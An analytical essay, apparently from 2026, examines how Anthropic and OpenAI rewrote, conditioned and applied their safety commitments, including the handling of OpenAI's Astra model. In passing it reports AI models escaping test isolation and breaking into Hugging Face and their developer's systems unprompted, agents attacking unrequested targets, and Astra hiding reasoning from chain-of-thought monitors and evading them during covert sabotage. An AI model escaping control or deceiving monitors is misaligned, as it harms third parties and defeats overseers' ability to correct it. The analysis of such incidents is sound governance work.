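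His history is accurate about the general idea but less accurate about Anthropic's first policy. He writes that the policy always warned that the company might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. In 2023 the closest language was the clause about rogue states and imminent catastrophe, and the footnote about rivals' models implied the opposite. The broader warning appeared in October 2024. Anthropic did not rely on it in February 2026, since version 3.0 says that the situation in which careless rivals overtake a developer that has paused "has not yet arisen".

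Karnofsky also objects to treating every loosening as dishonourable. "It should be hard to change good policies for bad reasons", he writes, not hard to change any policy for any reason. He argues that if people punish companies for admitting mistakes, companies will keep bad rules or follow them only in form. Mowshowitz answers that the prospect of public anger was the only thing enforcing the commitments.

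Many of the critics don't think Anthropic should have kept the rule. Habryka calls the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thinks the company was right to abandon it but should still answer for having made the promise. Mowshowitz agrees, and thanks Anthropic for saying so in advance. He argues that from now on the company should say it "intends" to do things, because it has shown that it will withdraw a commitment when it changes its mind.

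Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI were critical at first and became more positive. They compare three options for Anthropic: keep the promise and pause, keep it and use the exception when the time came, or drop it openly and publish more information. They prefer the last, since the first would mean falling behind and the second would tempt Anthropic to understate the danger it was adding. They had never thought a pause likely. But they also point out that releasing a model in defiance of the promise would have caused a scandal, while a report in which Anthropic admits to high risk and defends the release will not. Chris Painter of METR worried about a similar loss. Without a threshold that sets off an alarm, he said, danger could rise gradually and no single moment would prompt anyone to act.

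### Amendments since the rewrite

Anthropic amended the new policy four times in less than five months, and some of the changes strengthened it. In April the company gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports, and added that it might consider pausing even when the policy did not require it.

Other changes moved the thresholds. In February, the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons covered a model that could significantly help, for instance, a moderately funded team with expert support. Since May, it has covered only a model that can replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists. That is harder to meet, but the May edition also lowered the required harm from far greater than that of COVID-19 to about the same.

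In July Anthropic revised the threshold for models that automate AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress roughly doubles in speed, probably because of automation. Suppose AI systems normally improve ninefold each year, by the company's combined measure of computing power and efficiency. Doubling the speed would fit two years of progress into one, an 81-fold improvement. If progress would have slowed to threefold without AI tools, and the tools keep it at ninefold, this does not count under the July edition, because the tools might only be sustaining the trend instead of accelerating it.

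The company says this threshold has been difficult to define, and the revisions may well be honest attempts to define it. They also matter less than they would have a year earlier, because crossing the threshold no longer brings an unconditional duty to stop.

### A rule withdrawn before it applied

A developer that weighs its promises against the benefits of breaking them would be expected to change them when they get in its way. The change to the insider clause closely fits this pattern, because Anthropic made it just before a launch that the old wording might have blocked. The February rewrite fits less well, since Anthropic says it changed the policy "before we reach these higher levels", and no particular model is known to have been waiting for the change. Gizmodo noted that the rewrite came in the same week as a confrontation with the Pentagon over military uses of Anthropic's models,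 but thought it might have come then anyway. Thomas's recollection that staff had been able to read similar drafts for at least three months supports this.

On a charitable reading, Anthropic behaved as an honest company should. It found that it would probably not keep a promise and admitted this early, when customers, employees and lawmakers could still react. It accepted bad headlines that it could have postponed, whereas a firm that cared only about its reputation might have kept the promise until doing so required a sacrifice. Anthropic could also have drawn less attention by defining the ASL-4 and ASL-5 safeguards so that they were easy to meet, which it says it rejected as contrary to the spirit of the policy, or by continuing to find that its models fell just short of the thresholds.

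Karnofsky reports that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the higher thresholds within two years. He thinks the company could not plausibly be ready for state-backed attackers by then unless it paused, perhaps for years, or put so much effort into security that the effect would be similar. He thinks slowing down this much would be bad for Anthropic. The critical reading of these facts is that the company kept its promise while that meant adding filters and annoying some customers, and withdrew it when keeping it would probably have meant years of delay. Ayres and Braithwaite described firms that were responsible up to a certain cost, and an outsider would expect such a firm to do the same. It would also prefer to amend its policy early, since changing a policy in February causes less outrage than breaking a promise attached to a named product.

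An example with invented probabilities shows how much an outsider can learn from when a lab rewrites a promise that will soon require a very long pause. A lab that treats the promise as binding has a 55 per cent chance of keeping it, a 40 per cent chance of rewriting it early because it has come to think the rule harmful, and a 5 per cent chance of rewriting it at the last minute. For a lab that treats the promise as a priced risk, the chances are 10, 70 and 20 per cent. An outsider who began at 50 per cent would then put the chance that the lab is bound at 36 per cent after an early rewrite, 20 per cent after a late one, and 85 per cent if the lab kept the promise.

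Even the claim that the rewrite came early depends on how Anthropic interpreted ambiguous tests. Mowshowitz thinks the company was already making decisions mostly by whether its own arguments seemed reasonable by the time it released Claude Opus 4.6.

Karnofsky's stated aims are more informative than the date. He says companies should seek "the most risk reduction we can get per unit of business pain". He doesn't value business goals for their own sake, but fears that rules that burden companies heavily for little benefit will provoke a backlash and be followed only on paper. He was speaking for himself, but he led the rewrite, and he is arguing that developers should weigh the burden on their business against the benefit of a safety rule. A developer that reasons this way may be public-spirited, but it will still give up a promise once the burden seems too great for the benefit.

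Hubinger once predicted a substantial chance that the commitments would at some point force Anthropic to pause, and Habryka set up a prediction market on the question. By April 2026 the market probability was about zero. Mowshowitz has said that if Anthropic ever does pause for an extended period at serious cost to itself, he will publicly admit he was wrong.

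## Promises that depend on what competitors do

A competitor condition makes a developer's safety commitment depend on what rival developers do. Anthropic adopted several in February 2026, when it withdrew its promise to pause alone, and OpenAI has had one since April 2025. These conditions make sense because one company's restraint achieves little if others release models with the same dangerous ability. But they may also permit a developer to launch whenever a rival does.

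### The clauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's condition is in its 2025 framework. OpenAI (2026) still described that framework as its foundation in May 2026, three months before it began a rewrite. If another company develops or releases a model with High or Critical ability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in that area. To do so, it must "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to show that they are.

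Fortune (2025) took this to mean that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The framework's text allows that reading, but it lets OpenAI weaken its safeguards, not drop them, and it doesn't expressly lift the separate rule to halt development of a Critical model. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), mentions only a rival's release, while the framework also covers models a rival has developed but not released, and outsiders could hardly check a claim about such a model.

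Suppose a rival releases a model as good at biology as Heron, the hypothetical model whose filters testers beat in an afternoon, and the rival's filters fail in ten minutes. Heron's developer could truthfully say that its own filters are better, but it would still have to show that a second weakly protected model adds little danger and publicly admit that it was lowering its standard.

OpenAI can also take rivals into account without any such announcement. When its Safety Advisory Group decides whether the safeguards for an ordinary release are good enough, it considers, among other factors, the risk from other companies' models. A careless launch elsewhere could therefore change a close decision even if OpenAI never invoked the exception.

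Anthropic's conditions work the other way round. Its policy contains no general duty to delay, but its rivals' situation can create one. An appendix sets out three scenarios and requires delay in two of them. In the appendix, a "highly capable" model is one that crosses the company's threshold for automating AI research.

| Condition | What must be true of rivals | What the developer then does | If the evidence is unclear |
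|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: careless rival | One has a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | May lower its own safeguards, subject to the four checks | Safeguards stay as they are |
| Anthropic: clear lead | None will soon have a highly capable model | Delays until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone | No duty to delay |
| Anthropic: careful rivals | All those with highly capable models, or about to have them, can argue strongly that the risk is contained | Delays until it matches or exceeds their protections | No duty to delay |
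| Anthropic: better safeguard elsewhere | One has a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Makes a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying | No duty to act |

The last column shows the most important difference between the two companies. When there is doubt about a rival, OpenAI's safeguards stay in place, but Anthropic can continue because its duty to delay begins only with "clear" or "strong" evidence. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies.

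None of the appendix's scenarios covers a careless rival that is level with Anthropic or close behind. Yet Anthropic's stated reason for the rewrite was that careless rivals might overtake a developer that had paused. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause in cases the appendix leaves out.

Google DeepMind and Meta had looser conditions in the frameworks they published in February 2025. Google DeepMind presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Meta set its highest threshold at a model that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic attack. Under that wording, a rival's release could take Meta's model below the threshold, since the model would no longer be unique. OpenAI, which drew partly on Meta's framework for its criteria, avoided this problem by comparing its models with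 a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for new biological weapons also has a fixed baseline, a world with only the AI models of 2023.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the danger that a developer's model adds to what other developers' models already pose. If criminals can already get help with a weapon from a rival's model, a second model with the same weakness may help few additional people. Its marginal risk for that kind of misuse would then be low, even if it would be dangerous on its own.

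This reasoning doesn't work for dangers that each model adds separately. Suppose two labs each train a model that has a 2 per cent chance of escaping its makers' control and doing great damage. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.98², or 3.96 per cent. The second lab adds nearly two percentage points, almost as much as it would if the first did not exist, so the first lab's recklessness does not excuse the second's. OpenAI's clause covers all three of its capability categories, including AI that improves AI, where loss of control is one of the main concerns.

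Even for misuse, marginal reasoning can be correct for each developer and still lead to disaster if they all act on it. Suppose five labs sell models that will help anyone make a weapon. Each lab can correctly say that fixing its own model would change almost nothing, because criminals would use the other four. If all five act on this reasoning, none of them fixes its model, even though fixing all five would remove the danger.

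Anthropic defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that its systems' risks are relatively lower given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If a rival would hold back after seeing Anthropic do so, the rival's risk is avoidable, and Anthropic can't treat it as fixed.

Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust have to approve a Risk Report only if marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision to go ahead. If Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high and relies even partly on the marginal risk argument, it must use the report to compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how much the comparison counted, and describe the benefits of continuing. It must also describe what it did to alert the public and encourage regulation.

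The policy doesn't define "a major role". The Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy, and so can influence whether the report needs approval beyond the officer's own and the chief executive's. The board and the trust receive every report, but could object only after the executives have decided.

### Whether a lone pause makes the world less safe

Anthropic argues that its promises should be conditional because the risk to society depends on all developers. It says that if one responsible developer pauses while others continue without strong protections, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic concludes that an unconditional promise to pause could make the world less safe. Economists call this a collective action problem, because everyone would gain if all held back but nobody gains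 by holding back alone.

Risk clearly depends on all developers, but the example of the two uncontrolled models shows that this doesn't mean any one developer's share is small.

Whether a lone pause puts the least careful developer in front depends on who is second and how far behind they are. If the second lab is about as careful as the first, little is lost when they change places. A leading lab can also pause for a while and stay in first place. A lab that is six months ahead can pause for four months to finish its safeguards and still launch two months before its nearest rival, but if the safeguards take nine months, it launches three months after.

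Anthropic promises that when it is in the lead, it will delay "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". In the nine-month case, that promise would lapse before the safety work was finished. If Anthropic began with a six-month lead and considered two months the smallest significant lead, it would wait four months and could then go ahead with five months of safety work left. The policy doesn't say how large a significant lead is, and Anthropic is the judge. Rivals keep their unreleased models secret, and a company that wants to launch has a motive to believe that those models are strong.

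In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observed in September that Anthropic was winning the AI race. Being ahead is not clear evidence that nobody else will soon have a comparable model, so Anthropic could lead the market for a long time without being obliged to delay.

The claim about safety research is weaker, because a lab that paused could keep studying its current models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes current models in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) as "an almost endless gold mine" of insight into how to build AI well and what can go wrong.

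Anthropic has a better argument about influence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says that when recruits join because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He recalls that those companies almost always became much more interested in the practice. He thinks this works best for the leading company but also works to some extent for one that is behind. This is a chief executive's account of his own company's influence, but the mechanism is plausible, and a long pause would presumably weaken it.

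A developer that pauses alone makes the world less safe only if the influence it loses would have reduced risk by more than the pause does. Suppose that releasing an unready model would add one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe. If pausing loses the developer influence that would have cut the risk from its rivals by half a point, the pause still lowers the total risk by half a point. If that influence would have cut the risk by two points, the pause raises the total by one. Nobody has measured either quantity, and a developer is a poor judge of its own importance. Any developer that considers itself more careful than its rivals can argue that its own pause would make the world less safe, and probably most of them do consider themselves more careful.

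The argument also doesn't fully justify what Anthropic did in February. It justifies an exception for when a careless rival is about to overtake the developer, and Anthropic's policy had included that exception since October 2024. It doesn't justify dropping the duty to delay when nobody knows what rivals are doing.

### When a promise to match a rival holds

Two labs are each deciding whether to hold back their most dangerous work. In the table below, the first number in each cell is what Lab A gains per month, and the second is what Lab B gains. The units are arbitrary.

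| | Lab B holds back | Lab B presses on |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Lab A presses on** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each lab's payoff is one higher if it presses on, whatever the other lab does. Without an agreement, both press on and get 1 each, though they could have had 3 each if both had held back. If Lab A promises unconditionally to hold back, Lab B presses on and gets 4.

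Suppose each lab instead promises to hold back for as long as the other does. If each can see at once when the other resumes, neither can keep the payoff of 4 from resuming alone, because its rival will resume too. Each lab is then choosing between 3 if both hold back and 1 if both resume, so neither resumes.

Cheating becomes attractive if it takes long enough to discover. The cheater gets 4 a month until the other lab finds out, and 1 a month afterwards. Over a year, holding back is worth 36, while cheating that stays hidden for *k* months is worth 4*k* + (12 − *k*). That is more than 36 when *k* is greater than 8, so with these numbers cheating is the better choice if it stays hidden for more than two-thirds of the time left in the contest. A promise could therefore hold while both labs expect years of competition, but fail once they expect the race to end in four months, if a secret training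 run could stay hidden for three.

Mistrust can also stop labs from slowing down when neither wants to cheat. Suppose each 4 in the table were a 2, so that each lab would rather share a slowdown than lead alone, perhaps because its managers fear an accident. If Lab A thinks there is a chance *s* that Lab B is holding back, then holding back is worth 3*s* to Lab A on average, and pressing on is worth 2*s* + (1 − *s*), or 1 + *s*. Lab A should therefore hold back only if *s* is more than one half. If each lab puts the chance at 40 per cent, both press on, as each suspected the other would.

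Anthropic's promise to match careful rivals requires strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, is careful. The more such competitors there are, the harder this is to establish. If Anthropic were 80 per cent sure that each of four competitors was careful, and the four were independent, it would be only 41 per cent sure that all of them were.

As a remedy, Amodei proposes that each company give outside evaluators access like an employee's, which he calls the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. These evaluators could notice a secret training run much sooner than a rival would, provided the company showed them all its computers. They could also help judge which company is ahead, which Anthropic decides for itself under its current policy.

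### An exception or a price

A promise with an exception is still a limit if the developer's own commercial gain cannot trigger the exception. OpenAI's clause is a limit as written, because it allows weaker safeguards when the world has become more dangerous and does not list lost revenue as a condition. But a rival's launch that raises the danger will often take customers too, so OpenAI could invoke the clause for either reason, and outsiders could not tell which from the announcement.

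Two less common situations would reveal OpenAI's motive. If a rival with excellent safeguards won half of OpenAI's customers, the exception would not apply and OpenAI would have to keep waiting. Releasing early anyway would show that it was responding to the money. If an obscure developer gave away a dangerous model that competed with none of OpenAI's products, OpenAI would gain little commercially by invoking the exception. Invoking it anyway would suggest that the company believes its own argument about risk.

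Anthropic's promise for when it leads is closer to a priced risk. The company undertakes to use its lead for safety but may stop before the lead is gone, which limits the sacrifice to a number of months, much as a price would limit it to a number of dollars. Anthropic could answer that it values the lead for the good it can do with it. That may be sincere, but the same months also bring in revenue, and the wording doesn't distinguish between the two motives. The promise to match careful competitors looks more like a binding limit, because Anthropic would have to delay for as long as matching them took. But a single careless competitor at the frontier would release it from that promise.

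### The 2026 calls for everyone to slow down

On 28 July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, puts the number of employees at 1,134.

In September, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also called for an industry slowdown, on the same day that the company reported 3.1 workdays by AI agents for each human workday, according to *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026). A few days later, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was talking to staff about a voluntary pause coordinated with rival labs. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) noted that the company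 had reasons besides caution to slow down, since it was short of computing power and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

Amodei's first essay appeared that weekend. He was newly worried because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He wanted developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help because some of this coordination is legally difficult. He also wanted democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones. The only step Anthropic committed to taking on its own was admitting the evaluators, which could embarrass it but doesn't require any delay.

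Axios reports in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to the call and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed it. Their support is little evidence of whether they treat their own promises as binding limits or as priced risks. In the payoff table, both labs prefer a payoff of 3 to a payoff of 1, so a developer that treats all its promises as priced risks has as much reason to recommend shared restraint as one that treats them as binding.

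The US government's first response was much milder. On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord is voluntary and not legally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

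In November, Amodei proposed legislation that would make some of the restraint mandatory for every leading developer. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and let the government block risky training. It would also make a developer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely, though he gives no test for deciding this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without much argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

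OpenAI made its own proposal on 30 November. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that labs should agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, and should prove their safeguards before passing each threshold. They argued that shared rules would keep cautious labs from falling behind, and said that OpenAI's pause in September had come "at a real competitive cost". They suggested perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as a common measure. They didn't specify in their post where the first limit should be, who would check the scores or what would happen to a lab that cheated. A shared measure makes a promise to match competitors' restraint clearer, but a lab that reports its own score can still continue development in secret.

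Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", a term for an industry bending regulation to its own advantage. Karpf had already pointed out that Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI and preparing to sell shares to the public, and a slowdown could protect its position. Amodei wrote in September that his company had supported regulation even when critics accused it of regulatory capture.

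The plan's details count somewhat against Sacks's charge. A compulsory wait before using a much stronger model would often constrain the leading lab first, and Anthropic recommends in its policy that smaller developers be spared unnecessary paperwork. Altman had little reason to welcome a slowdown that only preserved a competitor's lead. But all the large developers might gain from rules that made an expensive race cheaper or that newcomers found hard to meet, so their agreement doesn't refute the charge. Self-interest also wouldn't make the rule a bad one. The pulp mills made their largest pollution cuts mainly under rules that also bound their competitors.

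## A promise to halt put to the test: OpenAI's Astra model

OpenAI's rule to halt development of any model at the Critical level did not mention rivals. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model it was preparing to release, might have reached that level in cybersecurity. OpenAI could be the first leading lab to commit to slowing one of its own models because of its hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

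### What the halt rule requires

Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a model that is Critical in cybersecurity until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many important, well-protected systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. OpenAI listed its own infrastructure among the possible targets, which helps explain why the rule covers development as well as release.

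Read literally, the word "specified" lets OpenAI end the halt by writing down a standard before it has built any safeguards. The framework narrows this gap elsewhere by requiring safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk while a Critical model is in development. But OpenAI did not say how detailed the standard had to be or whether it would publish the standard. It did not define "development", which might mean only training or might include testing the model and using it inside the company. It also left unclear whether the halt begins when staff suspect that a model is Critical or when they are sure.

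In 2025 OpenAI had not yet written the standard. Its list of required security practices covers only High models, and it expected to update the framework again before any model became Critical. It had not made that update when Astra's test results arrived, so it had to write the standard while Astra was on hold. A company in that position can choose a standard it can meet within weeks.

### From the Hugging Face incident to the release

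In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models were undergoing internal tests of hacking ability, with safeguards reduced so that testers could see everything the models could do. They got past the controls meant to isolate them and also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, and Astra was not involved.

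OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use internet-connected tools. It then reviewed each kind of work separately before letting it resume, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. This pause included some of Astra's training.

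| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | What was on hold |
|---|---|---|
| July | Disclosed the Hugging Face incident | Research runs with code execution or internet tools, and two weeks of training at around this time |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra | Astra work that did not meet new security controls |
| 18 August | Announced a rewrite of the framework | The largest planned training run and many Astra and cybersecurity workloads |
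| 28 August | Restarted a large training run | Some smaller experimental runs |
| 1 September | Confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient | Some smaller experimental runs |
| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra | Advanced cybersecurity functions for most customers |

The warning interrupted a publicity campaign. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess ‘critical’ hacking capabilities* (2026) notes that OpenAI had announced the previous Sunday that Astra had solved ten long-standing mathematical problems for about $2,000 each. That Thursday evening, staff concluded from preliminary tests and expert assessments that they could not rule out Critical hacking ability, and the company told the public the next day.

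In that announcement, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised isolated test environments, stronger encryption of Astra's weights and monitoring wherever Astra worked as an agent. It paused only the Astra work that did not yet meet the new security requirements. It also said it would eventually release the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). OpenAI was therefore publicly treating the pause as a launch delay before it had finished assessing how dangerous Astra was.

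### Whether OpenAI kept the rule

OpenAI never halted all development of Astra. It continued training and tests that met the new requirements, and after the two-week pause it carried on with smaller training runs. Whether this broke the rule depends mainly on when OpenAI finished specifying its standard.

On 18 August OpenAI wrote that since the Hugging Face incident it had "defined and started implementing" stronger security requirements. This is the closest it has publicly come to saying it had "specified" them. If OpenAI had defined all the requirements for Astra by 7 August, the rule did not require a full halt, and the company was right to stop only the work that fell short. If it was still defining them the following week, it should have stopped all work on Astra until it had finished. OpenAI's public accounts of August and early September do not show which happened.

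The company could also argue that the rule did not apply until 1 September, when it confirmed that Astra was Critical, and that its safeguards were ready by then. This argument is weak. In its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), OpenAI reports that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out. A halt that began only when staff were certain would also come too late to make much of the development safer.

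A better defence is that OpenAI respected the purpose of the rule. The danger was that a model able to break out of its test environment would do so, and much stronger barriers reduced that danger. Stopping every test of Astra would also have made it harder to learn what the model could do. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment research to the new environments first. The 2023 framework explicitly allowed work that made a dangerous model safer, but the 2025 halt rule has no such exception, so the defence depends on reading one into it.

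OpenAI does not appear to have published a general Critical standard before it resumed the large training run or released Astra. It did give examples of its new requirements, such as running programs written by a model in stronger isolation and arranging the network so that breaking one part of it would not be enough to reach the internet. OpenAI was also using its own models to attack these barriers in continuous simulations. The framework does not require the company to publish the standard, so the lack of one is not a breach. But outsiders have no document they can use to check whether Astra's safeguards met the standard, or whether the standard will be the same for the next model.

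OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) summarises an internal report on the safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group used that report to make its recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership then decided that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. This followed the framework's procedure.

The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which was responsible for assessing catastrophic risks (described in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. If the report was right, OpenAI broke up the team just before it had to write its most important standard.

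A regulator would also have had difficulty enforcing a full halt. OpenAI wrote the *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy laws in California and the European Union, and its highest level of hacking ability has the same definition as Critical. But its mitigation rules forbid only the deployment of a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. If that risk is acceptable, the company may approve continued development. The instruction to halt until a standard exists comes from the voluntary framework.

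### Whether Astra was dangerous enough, and safe enough

OpenAI could probably have defended a decision to rate Astra as High instead of Critical. The definition of Critical refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", and the company's experts tested the model against only a few. They gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and told it to break in. It succeeded after 29 hours, but the experts then found that the version they had given it lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to break into the official release. It also took control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

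Irregular, an outside security lab, tested Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of them, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

OpenAI gave more weight to its own tests than to Irregular's results, which it could have emphasised to avoid the Critical rating, and chose the rating that required more of it. This is evidence against the view that it interprets every doubtful result in its own favour. The evidence would be stronger if the rating had put OpenAI at a disadvantage on 1 September. By then the safeguards were ready and the launch was two days away, so confirming the rating delayed nothing and also advertised how powerful the model was. OpenAI gave up more on 7 August, when the evidence was preliminary and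 admitting that the model might be Critical meant slowing down.

OpenAI had another reason to be cautious about developing Astra. It tested the model on 22 targets modelled on the kinds of software it uses in its own systems, such as programs that run code or control access to the internet. Astra broke into ten, while GPT-5.6 Sol had broken into one. OpenAI says further layers of protection surround this software in practice, but the result shows why a halt rule covering only release would not have addressed part of the danger.

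The safety results were mixed. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding security systems in 56 per cent of attempts when it ran without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. Four private companies also tried to find tricks that would reliably defeat Astra's safeguards, and none found one that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure.

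But Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. OpenAI's monitors read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, and Astra was less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers asked it to sabotage a task secretly, it could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors. OpenAI disclosed this in its safety overview on launch day and said it was taking the trend seriously. Because monitoring was one of OpenAI's three main safeguards for Astra, a stricter judge might have wanted the problem solved before release. OpenAI's rule sets no numerical limit on the remaining risk, so the company could acknowledge the problem and still find the safeguards sufficient.

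### What made OpenAI slow down

The halt rule did not cause the two-week training pause. In its account of 1 September, OpenAI attributed the pause to the Hugging Face incident, and the company was already slowing its research before it reached its conclusion about Astra. Earlier in the week of 7 August, at the Black Hat security conference, Michael Dalton of OpenAI's technical staff said the company had started "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". A company with no safety framework might have done the same after its models broke into another firm.

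The changes on 7 August show the framework's own effect more clearly. Before then, OpenAI required its new monitoring only for training and tests in which advanced models used tools. Once it thought Astra might be Critical, it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools, including ordinary work by its own staff. It also applied its strictest security rules to Astra and to other cybersecurity research. These steps were in addition to its response to the incident, and OpenAI presented them as requirements of its framework.

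OpenAI's reasons for holding back its largest training run are less clear. The run was intended for future versions of Astra, and on 18 August OpenAI wrote that it wanted smaller trials and more evidence of good behaviour before going ahead. It described this as part of an approach that went beyond the framework. Axios reported that the company told reporters its new measures were not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face breach, and that it was tightening its standards as its models grew more capable. Both the breach and the Astra results would have supported holding back the run, and OpenAI has not said how much each contributed to the decision.

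Engineering work also caused some of the delay. After OpenAI decided that work on Astra needed stronger isolation, its staff had to move each workload to a new environment, and a "significant number" were still waiting on 18 August. Such a workload stays on hold until engineers move it, even if nobody is still debating whether it is worth the risk.

Competition would normally have pushed OpenAI to hurry. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its own safeguards prevented the sort of behaviour that might call for such a pause. But after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic had found that its models had also breached real systems during testing. OpenAI did not invoke its competitor condition in its posts of 7 August, 18 August or 1 September, and it was strengthening its safeguards at the time. Nothing public shows that a rival's launch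 determined when OpenAI restarted the large run or released Astra.

The government may also have influenced OpenAI's decision to delay. The Trump administration was developing a process for evaluating models before release, and a White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plans to delay. A company that hopes to influence new rules has reason to be seen behaving responsibly, whether or not it regards its own rules as binding.

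### What the pause cost

OpenAI says that securing its research environments took substantial engineering work and "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but it has not given a dollar total. The most informative figure it has released is that monitoring a model uses roughly 20 units of computing power for every 100 used to run it. At that rate, a company with a fixed supply of chips that monitored all its work could run only about 83 per cent (100/120) of what it ran before. OpenAI's actual loss is smaller because it does not monitor everything this way, and the overhead varies by type of work.

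Monitoring is a more demanding commitment than a two-week pause, because the company pays for it every day. OpenAI has extended a similar system to customers' use of Astra with tools, which it says takes significant computing power. The expense may also help explain the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI had not been monitoring all the training and other runs in which its models used tools, because it had concentrated on those it considered most dangerous. This looks more like an error of judgment than a calculated gamble, since the company gained nothing from the break-in. But monitoring fewer runs used less computing power, so the error probably saved OpenAI money until something went wrong.

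Testing was a smaller expense. One part of OpenAI's automated search for weaknesses in Astra's safeguards used about 200,000 hours on a standard AI chip. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that would cost $400,000, excluding the computing power used by the attacking models.

OpenAI also limited who could use Astra for advanced security work. It started with a small group of testers and planned to extend access to vetted defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would also stop some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix flaws (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). On a set of tasks that involved writing a demonstration attack, Astra completed 2.4 per cent with ordinary access and 92 per cent with Daybreak Blue.

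This was a smaller sacrifice than it looks, because OpenAI had already imposed a similar limit on a less capable model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which completed 5 per cent of the same tasks with ordinary access and 90 per cent with Daybreak Blue. The restriction therefore denied most customers a more powerful version of something they already could not buy. The new monitoring was a greater burden on them, since OpenAI warned that it might interrupt harmless tasks, including some unrelated to security.

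### The 27 days between warning and release

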